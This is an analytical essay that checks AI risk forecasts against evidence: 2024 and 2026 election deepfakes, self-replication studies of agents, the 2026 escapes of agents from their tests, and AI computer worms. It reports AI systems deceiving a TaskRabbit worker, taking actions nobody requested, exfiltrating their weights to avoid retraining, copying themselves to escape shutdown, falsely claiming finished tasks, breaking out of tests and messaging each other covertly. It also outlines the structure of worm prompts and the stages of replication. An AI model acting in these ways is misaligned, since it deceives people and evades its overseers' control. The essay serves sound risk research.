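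A fake call from President Biden asking people to stay at home went to between 5,000 and 25,000 phones two days before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, so the call did not change the winner, but it may have kept some people from voting. If one recipient in a hundred obeyed it, between 50 and 250 people did not vote because of it, which is a real harm even if it isn't visible in the result. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay expresses doubt that many people would believe the president was phoning them personally. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI, which would mean that warnings about deepfakes were part of the reason for the best-known American deepfake of 2024.

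Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election in December 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put far behind, had come first in the opening round in November with about 23% of the vote. Declassified intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign that used thousands of accounts and paid influencers without declaring the money. The court mentioned the opaque use of AI as well as undeclared funding, but the documents mainly described people buying and faking an audience for a real candidate, not deepfakes.

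Romania is therefore good evidence that online manipulation can damage an election, but not that deepfakes can. The campaign's organisers appear to have paid for reach, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that reaching voters is the hard part. Few of the warnings described another kind of harm seen in Romania, which is that a court can cancel an election because it suspects manipulation, even if nobody has measured how many votes it changed.

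VICE attributed the failure of the 2024 predictions to the poor quality of AI propaganda, which would mean that forecasters had overrated the technology. That may be true of much of the video, but a passable clone of the president's voice already existed in January 2024. The prediction that deepfakes would be widely used was only partly right. People made political deepfakes in many countries, but nothing like a tsunami of them. The prediction that they would do widespread harm did not come true. Tech Brew's *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* (2024) found little clear evidence of any effect on the American result, though some experts cautioned that the full story was not yet known. One person who spoke to NPR described a harm that counting fakes would not detect, a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people simply gave up.

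### The midterms of 2026

The small number of fakes in 2024 was a poor guide to the next American election. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, estimates that campaigns spent only about $50,000 on AI-made ads in the 2024 cycle (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). Spending on these ads kept rising in 2026.

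| Count | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 election cycle | – | about $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |
| After the election | – | $187 million |

The May and September figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Solender (2026) reported the group's October figures in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*. The last figure comes from Poynter. Deck (2026) reported it in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and said it was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount.

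To find the ads, the Wesleyan Media Project followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer and had its staff watch for AI visuals. It calls the result an undercount, because no federal law requires campaigns to disclose AI use and careful use is hard to detect. Part of the rise during 2026 may come from the group finding ads it would have missed before, but that can hardly explain a jump from $50,000 to well over $100 million.

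Total spending on political advertising had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Even the post-election figure for AI ads is less than 3% of that.

Most of this money went on showing the ads rather than making them. The October figures work out at more than $600,000 per ad, while a fake might cost only a few hundred dollars to make. A campaign that buys television time no longer has the problem of getting a fake in front of voters, so 2026 was a much harder test than 2024 of whether voters can resist fakes.

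Not all of the $187 million was spent on deception. The Wesleyan list includes ads that AI only enhanced, and some of the invented scenes could not fool anyone. In one ad by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, the Tooth Fairy complains that she can't afford her job under Governor Kathy Hochul. In a Pennsylvania ad, a fake Governor Josh Shapiro says that AI created the ad, then says things about data centres that the real Shapiro never said.

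Other ads were much closer to what people had warned about. The Senate Leadership Fund, a group allied with Senate Republicans, ran ads with fabricated scenes of Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments, and did not disclose the use of AI. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) describes an ad in which Hochul walks beside New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and tells him "don't say affordable". Neither the walk nor the remark happened, and the ad carried no disclaimer.

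In September, 69% of the ads on the Wesleyan Media Project list had no disclaimer about AI use, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending. On average, about 60% more was spent on an ad without a disclaimer than on one with a disclaimer. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, put the share of AI videos without a disclaimer above 70% in October. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, link the missing disclaimers to the patchwork of state laws.

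A disclaimer doesn't necessarily stop an AI-generated ad from misleading viewers. An ad in Michigan showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". It carried written and spoken disclosures that AI had helped to make it, and the group responsible defended it as grounded in El-Sayed's own statements. A viewer could know that no such game took place and still come away with a false idea of what the candidate believes. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor says that the emotional effect of an ad can last even when voters recognise that it is synthetic.

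James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was among the most frequent targets. An ad from his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, showed him scribbling on a Bible with a crayon and saying that God was non-binary. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) found that AI ads from a conservative nonprofit had distorted his words and positions. Talarico, who won the race, answered with an ad in which he walked among television sets showing the attacks and denied them. Another of his ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI".

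Reporting on the results suggested that the predicted harm had not occurred. NPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes "bruising" Republican losses up and down the ballot. About 90% of the AI ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, so the side that relied on them most did badly. This is also early evidence against Harris and Raskin's prediction, if AI advertising is a fair proxy for computing power. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try.

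However, election results can't show that the ads swayed nobody. Talarico won, so the attacks did not cost him the seat, but he might have won by more without them. A president's party usually loses ground in the midterms, so Republicans could have done badly even if the ads had helped them a little. Campaigns also tend to attack opponents they fear, so many heavily attacked candidates were strong to begin with. The same objections would apply to anyone who blamed deepfakes if Talarico had lost.

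The ads may even have backfired. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that distrust of AI is the one thing left and right seem to agree on, and that Paxton might have done better to rely on Talarico's real quotes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates, from the experience of one mayoral campaign, that such videos serve mostly to excite online supporters, who then share them and give money. If so, the spending is weak evidence of whether the campaigns thought the ads would win over undecided voters.

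Ad trackers also miss fakes that nobody pays to promote. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in outlets around the world, under the names of seven invented reporters. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said some legitimate outlets had published the work. Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that most popular chatbots couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

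By 2026, the claims about deepfake capability and use looked much better than they had two years earlier. Solender wrote before the vote that "the warnings about deepfakes are coming true", which is a fair description of what campaigns were making and broadcasting. Forecasters who expected heavy use of deepfakes in 2024 were right but about two years early, though much of it came from candidates and their declared allies rather than from anonymous forgers. The claim about harm still lacks support. The forecasts of harm in 2024 failed, and the forecast that a deepfake will one day decide a close race is unresolved.

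### Measuring the effect on votes

To find out whether fakes change votes, researchers would have to compare people who saw one with similar people who did not, ideally by choosing at random who sees it. For example, a campaign that planned to run an AI attack ad could randomly divide its target areas into three groups. Voters in the first group would see the AI ad, those in the second would see an ad making the same accusation with real footage and a narrator, and those in the third would see neither.

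Comparing the first group with the third would show how the AI attack affected the vote, and comparing the first with the second would show how much of that effect was due to AI. Campaigns ran attack ads long before deepfakes existed, so without the second comparison a researcher could easily blame AI for the effect of an ordinary smear.

Political scientists tested ordinary television ads in 2006, when Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let them randomise where and when some of its early ads ran. The ads had sizeable effects on voters' preferences, but these faded within about a week. If AI ads work the same way, a fake shown in September would have little effect by November, and one released two days before the vote, as the Slovak recording was, would be more dangerous.

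Size is the main difficulty. Suppose that researchers survey two groups, that support for a candidate is about 50%, and that they want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*².

Detecting a difference of one percentage point (*d* = 0.01) requires about 39,000 people per group, and detecting half a point requires about 157,000. A survey with 1,000 people in each group could reliably detect only differences of about six points, far larger than the margin in a close race. So a small study that finds no effect rules out a landslide caused by deepfakes, but deepfakes could still have caused a narrow win.

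Ballots are secret, so researchers can look up whether a person voted but not for whom. To measure vote choice, they would have to use surveys or assign whole precincts at random and compare the official results. Assigning precincts avoids errors from people misremembering or lying about their vote, but it needs more voters in total because neighbours tend to vote alike, so each extra person in a precinct adds less information.

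It is too late to run a randomised experiment on the 2026 midterms, but researchers could still compare neighbouring counties in different television markets. Residents of such counties are often similar but may have seen quite different ads. The comparison would need a good record of where and when each AI ad ran. If AI ads missing from the record also ran in the counties counted as unexposed, the comparison would underestimate the ads' effect.

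None of this would work for a fake that appears without warning, as in Slovakia, and no responsible researcher would release one before a real election. The best substitute is a survey already tracking the same voters when the fake appears. Researchers could then see whether people who heard the recording changed their minds more than people who did not. That comparison would still need care, because people who come across a damaging recording of a politician often already follow the politician's opponents.

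## Auto-GPT and the prediction of self-replicating agents

Of these warnings, the one about self-copying agents seems the most likely to have been wrong only about the date. The alarm spread in spring 2023, when free programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI let anyone with a paid OpenAI account turn GPT-4 into an agent.

### How Auto-GPT worked

Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a software company in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023. Users gave it a goal in plain English. Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student, asked it to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday, and described the result in *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, published in The New Atlantis.

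Auto-GPT sent the goal to GPT-4, which replied with a list of subtasks and a first action, such as a web search. The program carried out the action, added the result to its record of the run, and sent GPT-4 the goal again with the record. GPT-4 then revised the plan and chose the next action. This repeated until the model marked the goal complete, the user stopped it or the money ran out. When its first searches for O'Dell found nothing useful, the agent rewrote its search code and tried another search engine. It also booked a table, although O'Dell had only asked it to find one. Running the agent for a couple of hours cost less than 20 cents.

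GPT-4 kept no memory between calls, so any information it needed about the run had to be in the text the program sent, which had a maximum length. According to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, such programs got around the limit by storing earlier results in a separate database and looking them up later.

Users normally had to approve each action Auto-GPT took. Its "continuous mode" removed that requirement. The developers warned that the agent might then "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize", and O'Dell deleted everything after reading the warning.

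Somebody else soon used Auto-GPT to make ChaosGPT, an agent with the goal of destroying humanity, and posted a video of it on YouTube. ChaosGPT tried to start other chatbots with their content filters bypassed, but it never came close to hurting anyone. A person had typed in the goal, so the stunt was evidence that people would give agents terrible instructions, not that an agent would come up with such a goal or could achieve it.

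Auto-GPT also could not have copied the model it ran on, because GPT-4's weights stayed on OpenAI's servers. An agent could at most have copied the wrapper code, and every copy would have needed an account that OpenAI could close. Some people who discussed the program online in April 2023 found this reassuring and worried more about a future open-weight model that could do the same job.

### What people predicted in spring 2023

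It is hard to find a named person who predicted in spring 2023 that these agents would copy themselves by a stated date. Oren Etzioni came closer than most to predicting a loss of control. He told Kahn that agents built on GPT were potentially much more powerful than language models alone, and that it was "easy to imagine scenarios where they would be difficult to control". But he thought the most immediate risk was an unexpectedly large bill from OpenAI. Kahn's list of dangers included cyberattacks, fraud, misinformation and unwanted purchases, but not self-copying.

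OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document about the model, described autonomous replication, or self-copying, as a risk that "while speculative, may become possible with sufficiently advanced AI systems". It gave no date or probability.

Many people had doubts at the time. The investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that a lot would depend on how robust the agents were once the public gave them many unusual tasks. On AI forums, some people suspected the demonstrations made the agents look better than they were. Others thought GPT-4 was too weak to be dangerous but a model one or two generations later might not be. One person imagined an AI that "eventually" lived across the internet by constantly cloning itself, but didn't say when this would happen.

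Segerie came closest to making a dated forecast, giving a range in 2024 of six months to five years, which runs until 2029. Anyone who expected Auto-GPT itself to spread in 2023 was wrong. Most public statements were too vague to be proved wrong, so the episode is better evidence of how alarm spreads than of how badly experts forecast.

### What the tests found

Before Auto-GPT existed, researchers had built a similar program and tested whether it could replicate. OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR. The team put the model in a loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether the program, given a rented server and a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down.

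The tasks included setting up an open-weight model on a new server, planning sensibly around its own weaknesses and hiring people online for small jobs. In the best-known exchange, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The deception worked, but overall GPT-4 proved "ineffective" at replicating on its own. OpenAI added that the testers could not train the model further for the task and had not tried the final version, which was better at some of the things that had limited earlier versions.

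The same team published a fuller test in December 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. To meet its demanding standard for replication, an agent had to make money, use it to get more computing power, install its own weights on new machines, improve itself, and notice when a strategy had failed. The agent did not have to steal its weights from the developer, because the team wanted the test to remain useful if somebody leaked the weights.

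The team built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. Nearly all the tasks should have been easier than replicating on the real internet.

| Task | Agents that completed it (of 4) |
|---|---|
| Find a password in a computer's files | 4 |
| Make a phone call and say a set phrase | 2 |
| Look up an election figure on Wikipedia | 2 |
| List the BBC's ten most-read articles | 1 |
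| Eight harder tasks | 0 |

The agents completed nine of the 48 runs, and the best agent completed four of its 12 tasks. The eight harder tasks included three that an agent would need to do in some form in order to spread: setting up an open-weight model on a rented server, writing a new agent, and making sure that the agent restarted if its machine did. In the restart task, one agent issued a command that would have shut down its own program if that program had been running on the machine.

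Human overseers made the tests somewhat easier by editing a model's refusals into agreement and letting it continue, because they were measuring ability, not willingness. Even so, the team considered the agents "far from capable" of replication. They also thought it highly unlikely that casual users of the same models could come close without being able to train them further, and nearly everyone running Auto-GPT was such a user.

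### Why the agents got stuck

One cause was limited memory. When the record of actions grew too long, the simplest of the four agents dropped the earliest ones, so the model could lose track of what it had already tried. Delegating work to a fresh copy of the model saved space, but the messages between copies often left out essentials such as account details.

Another failure was repetition. More than half of one agent's unfinished tasks ended with the model trying the same thing again and again. The agents also invented results, blamed the wrong cause for errors and stuck to unrealistic plans. One agent, asked to count the dogs in a picture, set out to train its own image-recognition model and made up the training data.

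Small error rates also compound over a long task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* then completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 5 steps | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

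The middle column helps explain why people found the 2023 demonstrations so convincing. An agent that was 95% reliable at each step would usually get through a short video without a mistake, but it would nearly always fail at a task as long as setting up a copy of itself. One of METR's runs took more than a hundred actions, and the chance of such an agent completing a hundred without a mistake is about 0.6%.

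An agent can sometimes notice a mistake and recover, so one mistake does not always ruin a task. If the agent in the first row caught and fixed half of its mistakes, its effective reliability would be 97.5% per step and it would finish 50 steps about 28% of the time. The agents of 2023 did recover from some errors, particularly when the error message was informative, but they could not recover when they were stuck in a loop.

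The calculation also shows how a capability can seem to arrive suddenly. Going from 95% to 99% per step looks like a minor improvement, but it raises the chance of finishing 50 steps nearly eightfold. This supports the view that the warnings were early. However, the calculation can't be used to predict when the improvement will come, and for a while it didn't. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) reported that this newer model, which had all the relevant tools, scored 0% on replication tasks across 100 trials, although it completed some of the smaller steps. One task was to load an open-weight model onto a cloud computer that OpenAI had already given it access to.

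### Copying onto a computer the agent can already use

A few months later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, had made working copies of themselves. The leading companies' models could not do this, although they were much more capable. The "red line" refers to international statements that AI systems should never be able to self-replicate.

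Their larger study of March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models ten times each. The researchers told each agent to replicate itself without saying how. To succeed, the agent had to transfer its code and weights to the target, install whatever was missing, and start both the model and the agent program so that they answered new requests without help from the original. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. Larger models succeeded more often, from 10% of trials for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

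With only ten trials each, the individual rates are rough. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%. A single success still shows that self-replication is possible, and a model with 14 billion parameters can run on a personal computer.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models and found little risk, so the meaning of these results is disputed. The Fudan researchers replied that the companies had not published enough detail about the programs they wrapped around their models, and that better programs could bring out more of a model's abilities. They also argued that their task was harder than the companies' tasks because the copy had to be able to do everything the original could, including copying itself.

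The agents' task was easier in other respects. They did not have to earn money, rent a server or break into one, because the researchers had supplied a computer. The whole test ran in software containers on one physical server. Copying a large program onto an available machine and running it is roughly what a system administrator does when installing software. Doing this unaided is impressive for a model, but it meets only part of METR's standard. The easier task probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because GPT-4o had failed to load an open-weight model onto a computer it was allowed to use, and weaker wrappers may explain the rest.

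Press coverage sometimes made the self-copying sound more spontaneous than it was. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reported that 11 of the 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". In the paper, that figure comes from trials in which the researchers had asked for a copy. In separate tests, an agent working on another task learned of a planned shutdown, and in some of these tests it copied itself without being told to.

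### The steps still missing in 2025

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, built *RepliBench* to find out which parts of real-world replication models could not yet do. It divided replication into obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up on a new machine and staying there. The researchers gave five leading models 86 tasks in 20 families. The institute simulated outside services, such as payment companies, wherever it could.

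The best model had a better than 50% chance of success on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when the researchers used only the hardest versions. This is a generous measure of how close the model was to the full capability, because the researchers gave it ten attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any of them worked. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only about 7% of the time has an even chance of at least one success in ten. An agent loose on the internet might get ten attempts at renting a server, but probably not at stealing weights from a company watching for theft.

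The models did well where a service had a clear interface, such as a cloud company's website. They never passed the identity checks that banks use, and they struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights or to set up copies that would keep running. The AI Security Institute expected the identity checks to become easier for models very soon, because better image generators had come out after the tests.

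Its researchers thought a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but they cautioned that a model that passes all of them might still fail to do them in sequence, as the calculation about compounding errors suggests. Some scores may also be too low, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, and others refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation.

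### Breaking in and making a copy

In May 2026, Palisade Research tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). An agent had to break into another computer before it could copy anything to it. The researchers gave the agent one instruction and no further help. They counted a run as successful only if the new copy of the model answered requests.

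Only the Qwen models replicated themselves in this test. Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights are on their developers' servers, so they installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The headline figures for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models therefore measure how well they could break in and install a different model.

The improvement was very large. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4 in about seven months. Each figure comes from only a few dozen runs, but chance can't explain a change this big. The plausible range is about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6.

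These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in about 15% of all its runs. Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of its 40 runs.

The researchers recorded how far each run got, which shows where the older models failed.

| Stage reached | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Broke in and found the weights to copy | 35 | 37 | 35 |
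| Copied the weights | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the software that runs the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Copy answered requests | 2 | 6 | 29 |

All three could break into these easy targets almost every time. Opus 4 usually failed to move the files, and Opus 4.5 usually moved them but failed to get the copy working. OpenAI's GPT-5 logged in to the target in 45 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy. Assuming that every step is equally reliable is therefore too simple. One weak step can keep the overall success rate near zero while the other steps improve, and the rate can then jump once that step is fixed.

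Among the models that copied their own weights, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33%, and it needs only one graphics processor, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. That is close to the $1 Segerie assumed two years earlier when calculating whether an agent could pay for its own copies.

The copies could also make copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before the researchers stopped it. That run did not measure how often such a chain would succeed. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 9% for the second link and 6% for the third.

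A population of agents grows only if each copy produces more than one successor, on average, before somebody shuts it down. At a 6% success rate per attempt, that takes about 17 attempts. Air and colleagues found that a successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so an unnoticed copy could make 17 attempts in a day if it could find 17 suitable targets.

Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find suitable machines on its own, and they think finding them is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild. They told the agent which machine to attack, and each target had a single, simple flaw and no working defences. Each one also held login details that real websites rarely expose in that way. A target also needed a powerful graphics processor, which few internet-facing servers have. Anthropic's October 2026 study of small devices points to a way around this shortage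 of suitable hardware.

Outside experts accepted the result but found it less unusual than it sounded. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School told Live Science that the agent was "a worm with a planner attached" and that what was new was the speed of improvement.

Palisade used general-purpose wrappers and let them carry out every command without approval, which amounts to Auto-GPT's continuous mode. The basic loop had hardly changed in the three years since 2023, but the models inside it had improved a great deal. People who saw Auto-GPT and thought that a program of this kind would one day be able to copy itself were right about the design. Those who expected this in 2023 underestimated how good the model had to be.

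### Would an agent copy itself unasked?

In nearly all of these experiments, people told the agent to replicate, so the results mainly show whether agents can replicate. Part of the fear in 2023 was that agents would do so without being told to, and the evidence for that tendency is mixed.

Air and colleagues describe several experiments in which models tried to copy themselves without being directly asked to. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to do so when under pressure to keep a service running and given access to a group of servers. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

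Researchers had designed these situations to bring out the behaviour. The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its own tests, although its measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may not have a lasting drive to replicate. They expect such a drive to become more likely as developers train agents for longer tasks, since an agent that is still running is more likely to finish its work.

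Researchers at the AI Security Institute drew a less comforting conclusion from similar experiments in 2025, suggesting that models might be kept from escaping human control mainly by a lack of ability, not a lack of motive. If so, better scores on replication tests are more worrying than they would be if models had no reason to copy themselves. The institute observed no spontaneous attempts, which counts against this view, but only for the situations it tested.

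### The escapes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents did leave their test environments. OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to EconoTimes' *How an OpenAI safety test became a real-world cyberattack* (2026). In early August, Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed more cases on the same day. One agent had faked identities to plant malicious software and another had broken into a real website, according to Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026).

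Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counted five known cases in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Cross also reported an AI Security Institute study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). At least one case came earlier. According to Live Science, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said in December 2025 that their experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

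Agents also left messages for one another. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* described agents that had exchanged messages undetected for months. In September, Lacsina's *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reported that thousands of agents had been using an obscure German wiki as a message board.

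None of this is replication. An agent can break into a computer while its model keeps running on the developer's servers, so an agent that leaves a test network has not necessarily copied its weights. Malicious software planted by an agent is not a copy of the agent unless it runs the model or calls it. Messages may help later agents continue earlier agents' work, but the company can still switch off all the agents.

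It remains unclear whether any of the agents in these incidents also started a working copy of itself on an outside computer. Some indirect evidence suggests that no such case was known. In May, before the summer's incidents, a security expert named O'Reilly told Landymore that, as far as he knew, nobody had released a self-copying program of this kind "in the wild". At the end of October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) still described self-replication as something Anthropic expected soon, which would have been odd if a case had been confirmed in July. But journalists can miss things, and companies have reasons to leave embarrassing details out of their disclosures, so this evidence is weaker than a full technical account of each incident would be.

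The escapes do support another part of the 2023 alarm. Etzioni could easily imagine agents that were hard to control, and he was right about that danger, even if no agent ever copies itself. By 2026, several companies had admitted to temporarily losing control of their agents.

### What would count as the 2023 fear coming true

The fear combined several things that can happen separately, so it helps to decide in advance which events would confirm it.

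| Event | Does it confirm the fear? |
|---|---|
| An agent copies itself in a test network because researchers asked it to | No. It confirms the capability, and it has happened. |
| An agent leaves a test and breaks into a real company | No, unless it also starts a working copy of itself there. |
| A criminal releases an agent that copies itself from one stranger's computer to the next | Yes, for uncontrolled spread, but not for agents acting on their own initiative. |
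| An agent with an ordinary task copies itself to outside computers unasked and keeps spreading | Yes, in full. |

The worm that researchers released into an isolated network in June 2026 belongs in the first row, as does everything the Fudan and Palisade researchers demonstrated.

Someone who thinks the 2023 fear was merely early could forecast, for example, that investigators will document an agent replicating itself outside any test by the end of 2028. To count, the agent would have to start a working copy of itself on a stranger's computer, and that copy would have to do the same on another, with no person carrying out any of the steps. Requiring a second copy rules out a single lucky transfer. The forecaster should also say whether a copy counts if it relies on a model that a company runs elsewhere, since the company could stop every such copy by closing the accounts.

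Open-weight models have been able to copy themselves onto badly protected machines since May 2026. If none has spread in the wild by the end of 2028, people who still say the warning was only early will have to explain the delay by something other than weak models.

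## Predictions of AI-driven computer worms

Computer worms spread for decades before any used a language model, and those outbreaks show what a worm needs in order to do serious damage. Warnings about AI worms are therefore easier to check than warnings about self-copying agents. Since 2024, researchers have built several AI worms that work in laboratories, and some of these researchers expected such worms to appear outside the laboratory soon. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have confirmed an AI worm outbreak.

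The term "AI worm" refers to two very different designs. One is a piece of text that reaches an AI assistant in an email or a shared file. The assistant follows the instructions in the text and passes it on to other assistants. This kind can spread only where people let assistants read and send content unsupervised. The other is a program that breaks into computers, as ordinary worms do, but uses a language model to plan its attack on each one. It can attack any vulnerable computer, but it must either include a model or stay in contact with one.

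### A message that AI assistants pass on

The best-known text worm is Morris II, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described in March 2024. They named it after one of the first worms to spread across the internet, which Cornell graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988. Morris II targets email assistants that look up old messages to help write new ones.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides the worm's message into three parts: text meant to make the model put the message ahead of its other instructions, an order to repeat the message in whatever the model writes, and a harmful task, such as revealing private information. An email assistant files the message with the rest of the mailbox. If it later retrieves the message while drafting an email, the draft can carry the same text to the next mailbox. The worm can spread without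 the victim clicking on anything, but only if the assistant files, retrieves and uses incoming mail automatically.

The researchers tested the worm on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the American energy company whose internal emails became public after it collapsed. The assistants repeated the instructions and added sensitive details from the victim's mailbox to new emails. In one set-up, about one in five generated emails compromised another assistant.

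If one in five of the worm's emails infects a vulnerable assistant that receives it, the worm could sustain an outbreak, provided that each infected assistant sends enough of these emails before somebody cleans its mailbox. It would need to send more than five, on average, if every recipient had a vulnerable assistant, and more than 50 if only one in ten did. The laboratory result therefore doesn't show how far the worm would spread among real users, because that depends on how many of them let an assistant handle their mail without supervision.

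Wired reported in March 2024 that the team expected to see such worms in the wild within two to three years. That period ends in March 2027, so the prediction is unresolved. It is also quite easy to satisfy, because "in the wild" sets no minimum size. A worm that spread through a few strangers' mailboxes and then died out would fulfill it without doing much harm.

Anyone who still holds this forecast should expect a worm very soon. Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance of a worm in the third year, spread evenly over its 12 months, and a 20% chance of no worm by the end of that year. By December 2026, nine of those months have passed without a worm, which eliminates 60 of the 80 percentage points. The remaining 40 points are split equally between a worm in the next three months and no worm by the deadline, so the chance of a worm by March 2027 should now be 50%. A forecaster who finds that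 far too high has in effect abandoned the original forecast.

Researchers have meanwhile taken text worms beyond email. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of attacks that feed instructions to AI systems, describes AgentHopper, a demonstration worm that moves between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. Two of the survey's three AI worms completed five stages of an attack, and worms got through more stages than any other category. This is less alarming given that a worm, by definition, has to establish itself and spread. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studied worms that cross from one agent platform to another, again only in controlled research environments, and its researchers gave the platforms' maintainers advance notice.

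Attackers may have had little use for a text worm so far. Most of the attacks in the *Promptware* survey do not copy themselves. In one, a calendar invitation made Google's assistant operate devices in the victim's home. Someone who wants one company's secrets can send a message only to that company, and a message that also spreads to thousands of other mailboxes is more likely to attract attention.

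### A program that works out its own attacks

The strongest evidence for the hacking design is a worm that a team led from the University of Toronto released into an isolated network in June 2026. The team wanted to get around the main limitation of ordinary worms, which carry a fixed set of attacks and stop spreading once people patch the flaws those attacks exploit. Their worm examined each machine, wrote an attack for it, and tried something else if the attack failed.

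*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports 15 seven-day runs of an AI-driven worm on a network of 33 machines, which included Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices. The researchers planted common, real-world weaknesses on every machine. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations, and the average across runs was about five.

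The paper also reports that the worm broke into 73.8% of the network, but its own averages give 70% (23.1 of 33 machines). Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses found gives 73.8%, so that figure is probably the success rate per weakness. The difference is small and doesn't affect the main result.

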